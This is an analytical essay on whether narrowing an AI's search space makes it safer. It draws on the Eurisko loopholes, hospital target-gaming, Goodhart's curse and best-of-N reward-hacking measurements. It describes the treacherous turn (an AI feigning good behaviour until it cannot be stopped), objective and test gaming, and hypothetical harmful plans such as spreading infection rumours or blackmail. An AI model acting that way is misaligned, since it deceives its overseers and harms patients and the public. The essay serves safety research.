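Tic-tac-toe, as a purely logical game, avoids the problem of near substitutes because it is not rich. If the designers forbid the centre square, they can check the other eight and confirm that none plays the same strategic role while falling outside the definition of "centre". Chess is rich, but it avoids the problem because its rules define winning exactly, so programmers don't have to keep correcting the program's idea of a win.

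Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* points out that a chess player in a real room can also bribe the referees, so neither escape works there.

A critic commenting on *Nearest unblocked strategy* doubted that anyone would build an AI to maximize something and then add bans one at a time, because the method "looks totally doomed". The critic saw the example as an argument against giving AIs explicit goals. The person who replied agreed about the method but said other designs may have the same problem if any part of them picks the maximum of something over a rich space.

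The post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* offers a more hopeful answer. It describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and then a red one. The post proposes that the robot should treat such bans as examples of a general rule, which it should work out for itself, to leave vases alone. One reader objected that this works only when the intended rule is simpler than the unwanted ones. If people reward a robot by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest rule that fits everything it has seen.

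Another reader gave a real example, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which designed fleets for a naval wargame, a narrow field with written rules. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back to carry fuel. Eurisko used warships for this, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones from the rear. The rules allowed the swap, but players had previously used it only in desperation. From 1982 the organizers made swapping slower. Lenat reported that the new rules created more loopholes than they closed, including one that favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged to avoid slowing the fleet.

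### England's four-hour target

People do the same under pressure to meet a target. In the early 2000s the British government published star ratings for hospitals in England, and managers of badly rated ones risked public shaming and dismissal. Even before the 98% target of 2004, the ratings required hospitals to deal with a growing share of emergency patients within four hours. The share who spent longer than that fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004, although more people were using emergency departments.

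Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, ask how much of the improvement was real. Officially, 96% of patients were seen within four hours in 2004/05, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals commonly brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Some hospitals made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed those ambulances in reaching other seriously ill people. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed for every emergency admission within 12 hours, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

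The trolleys are a near substitute for what the government wanted. Other cases are closer to Russell's neglected variables. One hospital met a target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost their sight as a result.

Most of this happened inside the hospital, and all of it required only knowledge of how to run one. Domaining would have allowed all of it, because staffing, beds, operations and ambulance arrivals belong to the same field. The rotas-only AI from the earlier sections could not have cancelled an operation or relabelled a trolley, but it could have moved nurses into the measured weeks and left the other weeks short, and the head nurse might well have approved.

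The evidence is limited because nobody audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood rely on scattered inquiries and surveys. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organizations had gamed some target, and they conclude that nobody knows how far gaming offset the real gains. The LSE, where Bevan was a professor, quotes a more favourable verdict from the writer Nicholas Timmins, who has no doubt that the targets worked and that English waiting times fell sharply. The two views are compatible, since a target can produce both real and fake improvements. Managers, unlike a search algorithm, can also feel ashamed of a trick and decide against it.

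### Context disasters

Careful designers would test the AI before relying on it. A context disaster occurs when an AI behaves well in the tests and then does harm in different conditions, even though the way it makes decisions has not changed. In the simplest version, the AI has more options than it had in the tests.

Let M<sub>1</sub> be the AI's options during testing and M<sub>2</sub> the wider set it has later. The best-scoring option in M<sub>1</sub> has a V above 0, and the best-scoring option in M<sub>2</sub> has a V below 0. Arbital notes that this has the same form as an unforeseen maximum, with the options available in testing replacing the ones the designers thought of. Here, though, the designers' confidence comes from watching what the AI did rather than from imagining what it would do.

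Yudkowsky compares the tests to drawing balls from a barrel. You can infer a lot from a large sample about the next ball from the same barrel, but you have no guarantee about a ball from a different barrel. Corrections made during testing have the same weakness, because they remove only the extremes that can appear in a small option space.

This gives designers a reason to keep an AI narrow permanently. If version A of the hospital AI passes its tests and only ever writes rotas, the tests remain relevant, but if the hospital then switches on version C, it has learned little about the new system. A temporary limit may even do harm by making a badly chosen objective look like a good one.

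Arbital describes two other causes. One is the treacherous turn, in which an AI realizes that its goals differ from its programmers' and behaves well until they can no longer stop it. Yudkowsky compares it to a con man who hopes to steal ten billion dollars on Wednesday. He would hand over five-dollar bills on Tuesday just as an honest man would, so asking him for them doesn't show whether he is honest. The other cause, "revving into the red", is that some systems break down when they do more computation. For instance, an AI might start considering bizarre theories in which the universe is unimaginably large, and then base all its decisions on tiny chances of enormous effects.

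### Which of these failures narrowing could prevent

Narrowing the search can rule out an unforeseen maximum if people can check every option, as in tic-tac-toe, or prove something about all the options at once, as with a program that can produce only rotas. The same restriction prevents context disasters that come from new options, as long as nobody relaxes it.

Most useful tasks leave too many options to check. With billions of billions of possible rotas, narrowing the search can make unforeseen maxima and near substitutes less likely but can't rule them out. It helps partly because the gap between an option's score and its real worth tends to grow when a system picks the best of more options. Arbital similarly says that using limited tasks and a smaller search "might reduce or meliorate, though not by itself eliminate" the problem.

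Narrowing the search does not reduce the tendency towards extremes, since the best-scoring option in a small set can still lie at the edge of that set. It only limits how far away the edge is. Yudkowsky lists three ways to avoid edge instantiation: an AI that cares about everything people care about, one that never optimizes hard at any stage, and one that avoids large effects. He allows that there may be others, but he does not list a smaller option space. Limiting an AI's actions also would not prevent a treacherous turn if the AI already understood its programmers, because it could write harmless rotas for years while it waited for someone to give it control of the ambulances.

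## The argument for narrowing, premise by premise

On most useful tasks, narrowing the search cannot rule these failures out, so the argument for it has to be that it makes them less likely. Yudkowsky never sets out that argument step by step, so the numbered version below reconstructs it from his scattered entries. The wording is not his, and he might object to some of it.

1. Designers can vouch only for options that they have foreseen or can check.
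2. A wider search contains more dangerous options that they have not foreseen.
3. The designers' foresight does not grow in step with the search.
4. Narrowing the search removes such options, and makes none of the remaining options likelier to be chosen.

Therefore, narrowing the search lowers the risk that the AI will choose a dangerous option nobody foresaw.

Premises 1 to 3 explain why designers can't look through all the options in a wide search and remove the dangerous ones. All three could be true even if the AI had no chance of choosing a dangerous option. Only premise 4 connects the size of the search to what the AI does, and it is the weakest of the four.

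### What designers can vouch for

People often trust someone without foreseeing what that person will do. A patient lets a surgeon deal with whatever turns up during an operation, because the surgeon wants the patient to live. If designers could trust an AI's objective in the same way, they wouldn't need to foresee its options, so premise 1 matters only when they can't trust its objective. Arbital makes the same distinction between directing an AI and limiting it.

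Yudkowsky calls an AI cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. Arbital gives the example of a novice playing a top chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but can easily contain it in the wider world, knowing that it won't reach out and knock the board over. Whether an AI is containable therefore depends on the domain and on who is trying to contain it. A perfect tic-tac-toe player is also containable, as long as it can't act outside the game.

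Designers can't expect to predict an AI's exact actions, since anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well as Deep Blue. They can hope to be confident about the limits of its behavior, as the novice is about the board. Some limits are very firm. *Strong uncontainability*, a companion entry, points out that chemists know the rules of chemistry precisely enough to say that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. It contrasts this with human psychology, which is complicated and full of unknown pathways, and where the tricks people have already discovered were often very surprising. A program that can only produce rotas has firm limits like those in chemistry, but nobody can set such limits on the ways of frightening a town.

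People who fail to foresee an option may still be able to check it once they see it, but checking can fail too. The eleventh-century householder in the earlier example could not have told from a sketch that an air conditioner would cool anything. Yudkowsky calls an AI strongly uncontainable when it can succeed with options that people couldn't invent and wouldn't recognise as solutions if they saw them.

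This partly weakens the words "or can check" in premise 1. The householder had to know some physics to see why the machine would work, but could have learned a good deal about whether it was harmful without any, by running it in an empty barn for a month. The problem remains for plans that nobody can try out beforehand, such as a change to the whole town's health service.

SE Gyges, an essayist, thinks that demands for such foresight are excessive. In *Counting Arguments and AI* (2026), Gyges observes that a civil engineer can tell whether a bridge will hold without listing every possible arrangement of steel and concrete, and that cars run fairly safely although nobody tracks the atoms in burning gasoline. This is a good reply to anyone who wants designers to imagine every option individually. But the engineer has checked the bridge, using general knowledge about what steel can bear, and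 premise 1 allows for that. The gasoline comparison is less helpful, because an AI's search sorts through its options and keeps the one that scores best, while nothing in an engine does this with arrangements of atoms.

### Why foresight lags behind the search

Giving an AI more computing power, more knowledge or more fields to draw on doesn't make people better at anticipating what it will do. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that learning machines might develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers", a line that Yampolskiy (2019) uses as an epigraph in *Unpredictability of AI*. In *Development phase unpredictable* (2015), Yudkowsky argues that unforeseen maxima arise because designers can't search a rich space of solutions as widely as an advanced AI can.

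He also thinks that people search their own, smaller space of options badly. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* compares the designer to someone trying to open a stuck jar. Dynamite would open it, but the person never thinks of it because the brain looks for options it would like. Yudkowsky sees a problem with this explanation, since chess players do think of moves they would hate their opponent to make. He answers that seeing things from another side takes deliberate effort, which people may not make for an AI they feel warmly about. Even when they do, they tend to imagine familiar motives such as hatred. Nobody in our evolutionary past wanted to fill the world with molecule-sized smiles, so people have trouble imagining an agent that does.

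Some designers may not look for higher-scoring options at all. They notice that doing science raises the AI's score and conclude that the AI will do science, without asking whether something else would raise the score further. They picture an AI that pursues its objective as a hobby. Others resist the strange alternative after someone points it out. Yudkowsky compares this to an employee who wants a raise and tells the boss that the raise would make the project more efficient. A designer who likes a plan may similarly convince themselves that it best serves the AI's objective, and treat any higher-scoring plan as an attack.

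All this is speculative, as the entry admits, and rests on a few cases. Besides Schmidhuber's talk, they include a proposal in J. Storrs Hall's book *Beyond AI* to teach an AI what counts as a good outcome by showing it smiling faces. People can also unlearn such habits. A designer who has read about the dynamite may start looking for it, and could run a separate program that lists the best-scoring plans before the AI acts on any of them. Foresight can therefore grow, but Premise 3 requires only that it grow more slowly than the search. That seems likely wherever plans resemble the air conditioner, because a longer list doesn't help people who can't understand the plans on it.

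### How many plans a wider search adds

A real chess match offers many more ways to win than the rules describe. *real is rich* lists some: bribing the opponent with candy, drugging them, switching pieces while nobody is looking, and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. Each combines chess with knowledge from another field.

The number of plans that combine fields grows quickly as plans get longer. Suppose an AI knows ten fields, has 100 possible moves in each, and makes plans of five steps. It can choose any of 1,000 moves at each step, which gives 1,000<sup>5</sup>, or 10<sup>15</sup>, plans. Each field has 100<sup>5</sup>, or 10<sup>10</sup>, plans that stay inside it, so the ten fields together have 10<sup>11</sup>. Only one plan in ten thousand therefore stays inside a single field. The share is one in ten for two-step plans and one in a billion for ten-step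 plans.

| What the AI may combine | Number of plans | Time to read them all at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Moves from one chosen field | 10<sup>10</sup> | 27,000 years |
| Moves from any one field at a time | 10<sup>11</sup> | 270,000 years |
| Moves from two chosen fields | 3.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 880,000 years |
| Moves from all ten fields | 10<sup>15</sup> | 2.7 billion years |

Domaining removes 99.99% of the plans in this example. The remaining plans are still far too many to read, so designers could vouch for them only by knowing something general about the field. If operators let the AI combine just two fields, as Yudkowsky would have them do occasionally, it gets 32 times as many plans as either field has alone.

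Suppose that one plan in a million is dangerous, whether or not it mixes fields. The wide search then contains a billion dangerous plans, and the single-field searches together contain 100,000. Premise 2 is true here. But domaining has also removed the same share of the safe plans, so a plan drawn at random is as likely to be dangerous as before.

The case for narrowing is stronger if danger is concentrated in certain fields or mixtures of them, and Yudkowsky thinks it is. In a September 2021 discussion of how hard it is to align AI, fellow AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested to him that solving intellectual problems might be safer than trying to achieve things in the world. Yudkowsky replied (in the transcript, Ngo and Yudkowsky) that the danger arises when the problem forces a powerful mind to think about fields where dangerous strategies are easy to find. He expected the first usable solution,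 if there ever was one, to be 98% not thinking about unneeded topics close to dangerous inventions and 2% thinking about a dangerous topic without arriving at a lethal strategy. He considered designing tiny machines very dangerous, but less so than writing AI code or modelling human psychology in great detail. He gave no measurements, and the 98% is clearly a figure of speech.

An option space can contain dangerous options that nobody put there. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* begins with a malicious AI that designs a future that is as terrible as possible but passes every test people have thought of. The post then argues that the danger remains without the AI. If such a future is possible, the option space already contains it, and an unconstrained search for a future that passes the tests could find it.

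### The objection to counting options

The presence of a dangerous option in the search space does not imply that the search will find it. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticize this kind of inference in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), published on their AI Optimists blog. They dispute the argument that training will probably produce a schemer (an AI that pretends to share people's aims while pursuing others) because far more possible goals would make an AI scheme than would make it honest.

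They reply with a parody of the counting argument. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 worked examples of four-digit addition, and it learned to add. By the counting argument, it should have been hopeless at sums it hadn't seen. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and a function that gets the 992 examples right can give any answer to the rest. The number of such functions has over 430 million digits, and the share that gets even half of the other sums right is too small for standard software to compute.

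Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Many of these networks had internal settings quite close to those of networks that ordinary training produces. Ordinary training still led to a network that got 98.5% of the new examples right.

Gyges makes the same complaint about creationists, who calculate the odds of a working protein assembling itself by chance and conclude that evolution is impossible. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than drawing them at random. For example, the proteins that people use to see red and green are about 96% alike. Gyges extends the criticism to arguments that count the ways things could go wrong, and premise 2 is such a count.

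The size of a space doesn't determine what "at random" means, as *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) shows with an old puzzle. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and you draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. Nothing about the circle makes one method of choosing the line correct, and the chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on the method. It is a third if you pick the line's two ends at random, a quarter if you pick its midpoint at random, and a half if you pick a random radius and then a random point on it for the line to cross at right angles.

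The ten fields have the same problem. If a planner picks each step from all 1,000 moves with equal probability, one five-step plan in ten thousand stays in a single field. Now suppose each step after the first has a 90% chance of staying in the same field as the one before. A five-step plan stays in one field with probability 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%. The 10<sup>15</sup> possible plans are the same, but domaining would rule out only about a third of the plans this planner would produce, rather than 99.99% of them.

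Designers can learn very little from the number of dangerous options until they know how the AI searches, but the number still has some value. In the comments below *counting arguments in ai safety*, its author agreed that counting should give some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers actually train these systems. Belrose and Pope deny that counting gives any evidence.

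Defenders of narrowing agree that a search guided by a score doesn't sample at random. They reply that this weakens arguments from large numbers, but weakens any reassurance from dangerous options being rare just as much. A single dangerous plan among 10<sup>15</sup> would practically never turn up in a random draw, but a search able to rank all the plans would choose it every time if it scored highest. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2008, in a line Yampolskiy also quotes, that intelligence is unpredictable because it is creative, whereas a random number generator is merely noisy. Likewise, in Goldstein's experiment, ordinary training missed the bad networks, but his team found them by changing the score to reward them.

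In Belrose and Pope's own hospital example, a system asks a language model for N plans for surgery, has a second program estimate the chance that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They argue that a larger N would not lead the system to blackmail the hospital's managers or hack its own server, because the second program was trained on ordinary medical records, and nothing in those would make it give such plans an extreme estimate. They expect the second program to favour plans that fool it, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

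This offers some reassurance about scheming but very little about unforeseen options. A hospital that never operates will let some patients die, which nobody who set up the system wanted. Never operating is an unforeseen maximum, and by Belrose and Pope's own account it comes from picking the best of a great many plans. Their other evidence also applies only in part, because it concerns which network training will produce, whereas premise 2 concerns which plans a finished system will find.

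One of the commenters on their essay suggested that counting is fine as long as you multiply by probability. For each dangerous option, take the chance that the search finds it and then picks it. The risk is the sum:

risk = Σ P(the search finds option d) × P(it picks d, once found), over all dangerous options d

The count in premise 2 gives only the number of terms. Narrowing sets the terms for the removed options to zero, but it can also change the remaining terms.

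### Removing options can make the choice worse

The first half of premise 4 is true, since a subset can't contain more dangerous options than the set it came from. The second half is usually false. An AI that has to choose something will choose each of its options with some probability, and those probabilities add up to 1. If narrowing removes an option that had a 30% chance, the chances of the remaining options must rise by a total of 30 percentage points.

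Three options are enough to show the harm this can do. The AI picks whichever scores highest.

| Option | Score | All three available | After removing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | Chosen | Removed |
| Dangerous | 9 | | Chosen |
| Safe | 8 | | |

There is one dangerous option both before and after the change, but the AI takes it only after the change.

A one-week planning horizon could have this effect in the emergency department. Suppose that opening evening clinics scores 10, spreading the rumour of infection scores 9, and a better rota scores 8. The horizon rules out the clinics but not the rumour, which now has the highest score. The designers shortened the horizon to make the AI safer, but it now spreads a rumour that frightens the town.

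When an AI picks the top-scoring option, narrowing changes the outcome only if it removes that option. This can help if the option is dangerous, but can only do harm or make no difference if it is safe. The argument for narrowing is useful only to designers who can't tell which options are dangerous. They need some other reason to expect narrowing to help, and either of two reasons would be enough.

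#### Removing a larger share of the dangerous options

Let q be the share of all options that are dangerous. Suppose that narrowing removes a fraction a of the dangerous options and a fraction b of the safe ones, and that dangerous options score neither better nor worse than safe ones on average. The chance that the best remaining option is dangerous is then

q(1 − a) / [q(1 − a) + (1 − q)(1 − b)]

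This is lower than q only if a is greater than b. With one option in ten dangerous to begin with, the results are:

| Dangerous options removed | Safe options removed | Chance that the choice is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 10% |
| 90% | 50% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 36% |

Narrowing can lower the risk even if most of the options it removes are harmless, as long as it removes a larger share of the dangerous options than of the safe ones. With 100 options, the narrowing in the fourth row removes 9 dangerous ones and 45 safe ones, and the risk falls by more than three quarters. Removing nearly everything, as in the third row, doesn't lower the risk if it removes the same share of each.

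This gives a definite meaning to the remark in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* that cross-domain reasoning is the source of "a lot of the threats". Domaining removes a very large share of the safe plans (99.99% in the ten-field example). It lowers the risk by this route only if it removes an even larger share of the dangerous plans, so plans confined to one field must be dangerous less often than plans that mix several. That is plausible for dangers like the rumour, which draws on two fields, but less so for dangers like the tricks English hospitals used to meet their targets, which stayed within one.

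The formula leaves out a possible advantage of narrowing. If dangerous options tend to score better than safe ones, as Yudkowsky's examples of extreme solutions suggest, the number of options matters as well as the proportion that are dangerous.

#### Vetting what remains

If the designers have checked every remaining option and found it safe, the AI can't make a dangerous choice, whatever the scores. In the example of three options, they would have removed the dangerous option along with the first, and the AI would have chosen the remaining option, which scores 8.

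Arbital recommends something close to this, a whitelist of strategies, and explains why the strategies on a blacklist would be so hard to describe. At the level of molecules, the boundary between poisonous and harmless substances is extremely complicated, even though "poisonous" is a single word that people feel they understand. A cook who wants to avoid poisoning anyone does better to use a short list of familiar foods than to try to describe every poison.

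Vetting brings back the limits in premise 1, because designers can approve only what they can foresee or check. If they approve every option individually, the AI can only choose from their list. They could instead approve a whole class at once, such as all possible rotas. That would leave the AI with useful work, since no manager could rank 12 billion billion rotas by hand. But the designers would need good reasons to think everything in the class is safe, and this class includes the rota that puts the brusque doctor on the front desk. Yudkowsky suggests a compromise for searches across fields, in which the operators validate the results each time before the AI continues. They then need to check only the plans that come up, provided that they can recognise a bad one.

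To support the conclusion, premise 4 would therefore have to be that narrowing either leaves only options that the designers have vetted or removes a larger share of the dangerous options than of the safe ones. If the designers have vetted all the remaining options, the conclusion follows directly. Otherwise, it depends on where the dangerous options are, which nobody can work out from the size of the search.

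### Whether an AI that needs narrowing is already a failure

Even the repaired argument assumes an AI that would choose a terrible option if it found one. Paul Christiano, who saw the problem of near substitutes as an argument against giving AIs explicit goals, doubts that anyone should build such an AI. He argued that if nobody can write down what people want, designers have to build a system that doesn't maximize anything they have written down.

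This partly explains why the two men sounded further apart than they were. Where Yudkowsky would call a problem serious, Christiano would say he didn't expect it to come up, because any design with it would probably be unworkable for many other reasons. He expected sensible researchers to spend their time on designs that work or that fail for subtle reasons, and suspected that Yudkowsky had a lower opinion of researchers. He also thought many researchers who dismissed such warnings meant what he did. They didn't believe sophisticated AIs would pursue explicit goals, and hearing about the dangers of explicit goals only strengthened that view.

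Christiano's objection to bans also applies to narrowing. If a hospital's AI would spread a rumour of infection as soon as its search found that option, then narrowing the search to exclude the option is a poor fix, and the hospital should get a different AI.

Yudkowsky replied that other designs may have the same problem if any part of them takes a maximum over a rich space. He was looking for a claim on which he and Christiano really differed, and he thought that advanced AIs would contain such a part. He guessed that Christiano would disagree and point to approval agents, AIs designed to do whatever their overseer would rate most highly instead of working towards an outcome. Yudkowsky bet that these would also take a maximum somewhere, once somebody specified the design in more detail. He said he would edit the entry to make this condition explicit.

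The surgery planner supports his bet somewhat. The language model that writes the plans doesn't aim to avoid lawsuits, but a few lines of code can give the system that aim by generating N plans and keeping the one with the lowest estimated lawsuit risk. An approval agent that compared a million actions and took the one with the highest predicted rating would have the same structure, and it might choose an action that the predictor had misjudged. Narrowing could help in such a system even if its designers never wrote down a goal, because the maximizing step would have fewer options.

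Yudkowsky agrees with Christiano about more than this exchange suggests. The same Arbital entry warns designers against maximizing happiness minus a list of banned methods. Yudkowsky recommends narrowing for the reason Arbital gives, to keep dangerous searches from starting, and not as a way to make a bad objective acceptable. But he doubts that designers can build a capable AI with no maximizing step anywhere in it. If Christiano is right that they can, narrowing such an AI would remove useful options and add very little safety.

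## How much the number of options matters: the mathematics of choosing the best-scoring one

When a search ends by picking the best-scoring option, narrowing the search leaves fewer options to pick from. Statistical methods can estimate how much this helps. Depending on how the objective is flawed, narrowing can help a great deal, make little difference, or make things worse.

### The optimizer's curse

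Suppose the hospital AI has to choose between two rotas, each worth 10 to patients on some scale. The objective scores each rota either 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal chances, so each score is right on average. The AI picks the rota with the higher score. That score is 12 unless both rotas are underrated, which happens a quarter of the time, so the winning score averages ¾ × 12 + ¼ × 8 = 11. But the winning rota is worth only 10, so its score is too high by 1 on average. With ten such rotas, the winning score is 12 in all but one case in 1,024, and is too high by almost 2 on average.

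Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best option, whose score on average equals its true worth. The best option is also worth at least as much as the winner. On average, then, the winner's score is at least as high as its true worth, and the difference is the expected disappointment. The online encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options that are all worth zero. If the errors in the scores follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), the expected disappointment is 0.85. It is smaller when the options differ more in true worth. This pattern still held after Smith and Winkler corrected the paper's figures in 2007.

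Smith and Winkler had in mind people who estimate what they want and get it slightly wrong. An AI's objective can go wrong even if the AI computes it perfectly. The hospital can measure its average waiting time to the second, and the number will still differ from good care. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. If

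U = V + error,

then an option can score highly because V is high or because the error is, and a search for high U looks for both.

### When errors follow a bell curve

Let N now stand for the number of options. Suppose V and the error are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, so an average option has a V of 0. U then has a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of independent quantities add.

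The highest of a thousand standard normal draws is about 3.24 on average, so the highest U among a thousand options averages about 3.24 × √2. V and the error contribute equally to it on average, because the set-up treats them identically. The chosen option's V and error therefore each have an expected value of 3.24 / √2, or about 2.3.

| Options searched | Highest standard normal draw | Expected error of the chosen option | Expected V of the chosen option |
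|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 12 billion billion (every rota for 40 nurses) | 9.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Cutting a million options to a thousand at random makes the score more accurate by removing a third of the error, but it also removes a third of the value, so the patients are worse off.

Narrowing even makes a bad choice more likely here. The score reveals part of each option's V, and the rest behaves like one more normal draw. The chosen option is worse than average only if this extra draw would have been the largest of all N + 1, which by symmetry has a probability of 1 in N + 1. The chance of choosing a worse-than-average option is therefore about one in a million with a million options, and about one in a thousand with a thousand.

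The conclusion still holds when V and the error have unequal spreads, though the proportions change. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that V and the error contribute to the winning score in proportion to their variances. If the error has nine times the variance of V, only a tenth of the winning score comes from V, but that tenth still grows as the search widens. Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant with a similar observation, that picking the highest score is still the best strategy when the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution. According to the entry, nobody has yet convincingly written out the exact conditions under which Goodhart's curse applies.

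### When a few errors are enormous

In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose errors follow a power law with exponent 2, so that the chance of an error exceeding x is 1/x<sup>2</sup> for any x above 1. Among N options, about N/x<sup>2</sup> have errors larger than x. This number falls to one when x = √N, so the largest error is typically around √N, or about 32 for a thousand options and 1,000 for a million.

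| Options searched | Error, bell curve | V, bell curve | Typical error, power law | V, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 32 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1,000 | 0.003 |

The same cut from a million options to a thousand now shrinks the largest error about thirtyfold. It also raises V slightly instead of lowering it, though V is close to zero in both rows. V rarely exceeds 5, so a score of 1,000 is almost entirely error and gives almost no information about V.

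*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general versions of both results for errors that are independent of V. As the AI requires higher and higher scores, V rises without limit if the errors have sufficiently light tails and V has no upper bound. If the errors have much heavier tails than V, V falls back to its average.

The word "catastrophic" in their title is a little strong for this case. The AI ends up with an option no better than one picked at random, and in a hospital a random rota is usually mediocre rather than deadly. To do real harm, an AI would have to find options much worse than average, and neither calculation so far implies that it would tend to.

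### When errors cluster around bad options

That tendency can appear if the objective is less reliable for some options than for others. Arbital gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the AI's estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and the estimates for those have a standard deviation of $100. Each estimate is right on average, but at least one of the bad five will probably get an estimate that is much too high, so the AI picks a losing action about 90% of the time.

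If the search is narrowed to one action of each kind, the AI picks the losing action only about 38% of the time. The risk falls even though narrowing removes the same share of good and bad actions, because the bad ones are far more likely to get an extreme score, and each additional one gives the AI another chance to be misled by a high score. The formula in the previous section would leave the risk unchanged because it assumes that bad options score no better than good ones.

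Kwa and colleagues describe a case that doesn't require heavy tails. Suppose the objective measures very good and very bad options exactly, and makes errors only about mediocre ones. An AI that accepts only high enough scores will end up with mediocre options, because only they can have a large error. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that a search can do worse than choosing at random, even with normally distributed errors, if the errors vary most among the worst options.

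For the hospital, which options the score misjudges matters more than how many options there are. Average waiting time may be a fair guide to most rotas but a terrible guide to plans that work by frightening the public. Deleting 99.9% of the rotas would leave all of those plans in the search, while deleting every plan that involves public fear would remove the largest errors and hardly any good rotas.

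The calculations also assume that the options' errors are independent, but real options come in families of similar ones. Suppose a million rotas consist of a thousand families, each with a thousand near-identical members that differ only in which of two similar nurses works on Tuesday. The search then behaves as if it had only a thousand options, and the expected error is 2.3 rather than 3.4. Keeping one rota from each family would make the search a thousand times narrower but barely change the result. Searching within a single family would remove nearly all the selection for error and nearly all the benefit of searching.

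Smith and Winkler proposed keeping every option but discounting each score according to how unreliable it is. In the bell-curve case with equal spreads, this means halving every score, which corrects the overestimate but doesn't change which option scores highest. The discount can change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. In Arbital's example, suppose the AI knows which estimates are noisy and expects actions in general to be worth around $0, give or take $20. It should then cut an estimate of $96 for a noisy action to about $4, but leave an estimate of $12 for a reliable one almost unchanged.

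Arbital objects that the AI may be wrong about which scores to distrust. A wide search would tend to settle on an option with a badly inflated score that the AI wrongly trusts.

### Measurements in language models

Researchers can test all this with best-of-N selection, the method the surgery planner used in the previous section. A language model writes N answers to a question, and the system returns the one with the best score. Here the score, which serves as U, comes from a reward model, a program trained on examples of which of two answers people prefer. Lowering N narrows the search by effort. These experiments don't test limits on knowledge or on combinations of subjects.

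#### The first curves

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022, with models from the GPT-3 generation. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for them. Its scores counted as the truth, and smaller reward models learned from about 90,000 of its judgements. When the system selected answers by a smaller model's score, the true score first rose and then fell. The curve followed the formula

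true score = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants for each reward model, and d measures how far the selection has moved from the language model's ordinary answers. It is the square root of ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 2.4 for a thousand answers and 3.2 for 60,000. The true score peaks when d = α/2β. The team settled on the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the damage.

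Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't produce such a fall. They suspect that selection pushes the answers outside the range the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers might be better within that range, so the reward model keeps giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where extra length helps.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether heavy tails could explain the fall in Gao's experiments. They had two open reward models each score 30,000 strings of random text, and had one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, also score 16,000 strings written by a chat model. Most of the scores looked close to a bell curve, though Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring text also found no scores large enough to cause the fall. This is indirect evidence, since they measured scores rather than errors and could try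 only a tiny fraction of all possible texts. They conclude that the fall probably came from errors that depend on V.

#### Recent work on the top of the ranking

The shape of the curve depends on how good the options are at each rank. About half the time, the best-scoring of 64 answers is in the top 1% of everything the model might write. A reward model can therefore rank nearly all answers well and still give bad results if it is wrong about the top 1%.

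Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that as the number of options N grows, the true quality of the chosen one either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker claim that quality changes direction no more often as N grows than it does as one moves up the ranking. The weaker claim seems safer to rely on. If the top 1% of options were good, the top ten-thousandth bad and the top hundred-millionth good again, the chosen option could go from good to bad and back to good as the search widened.

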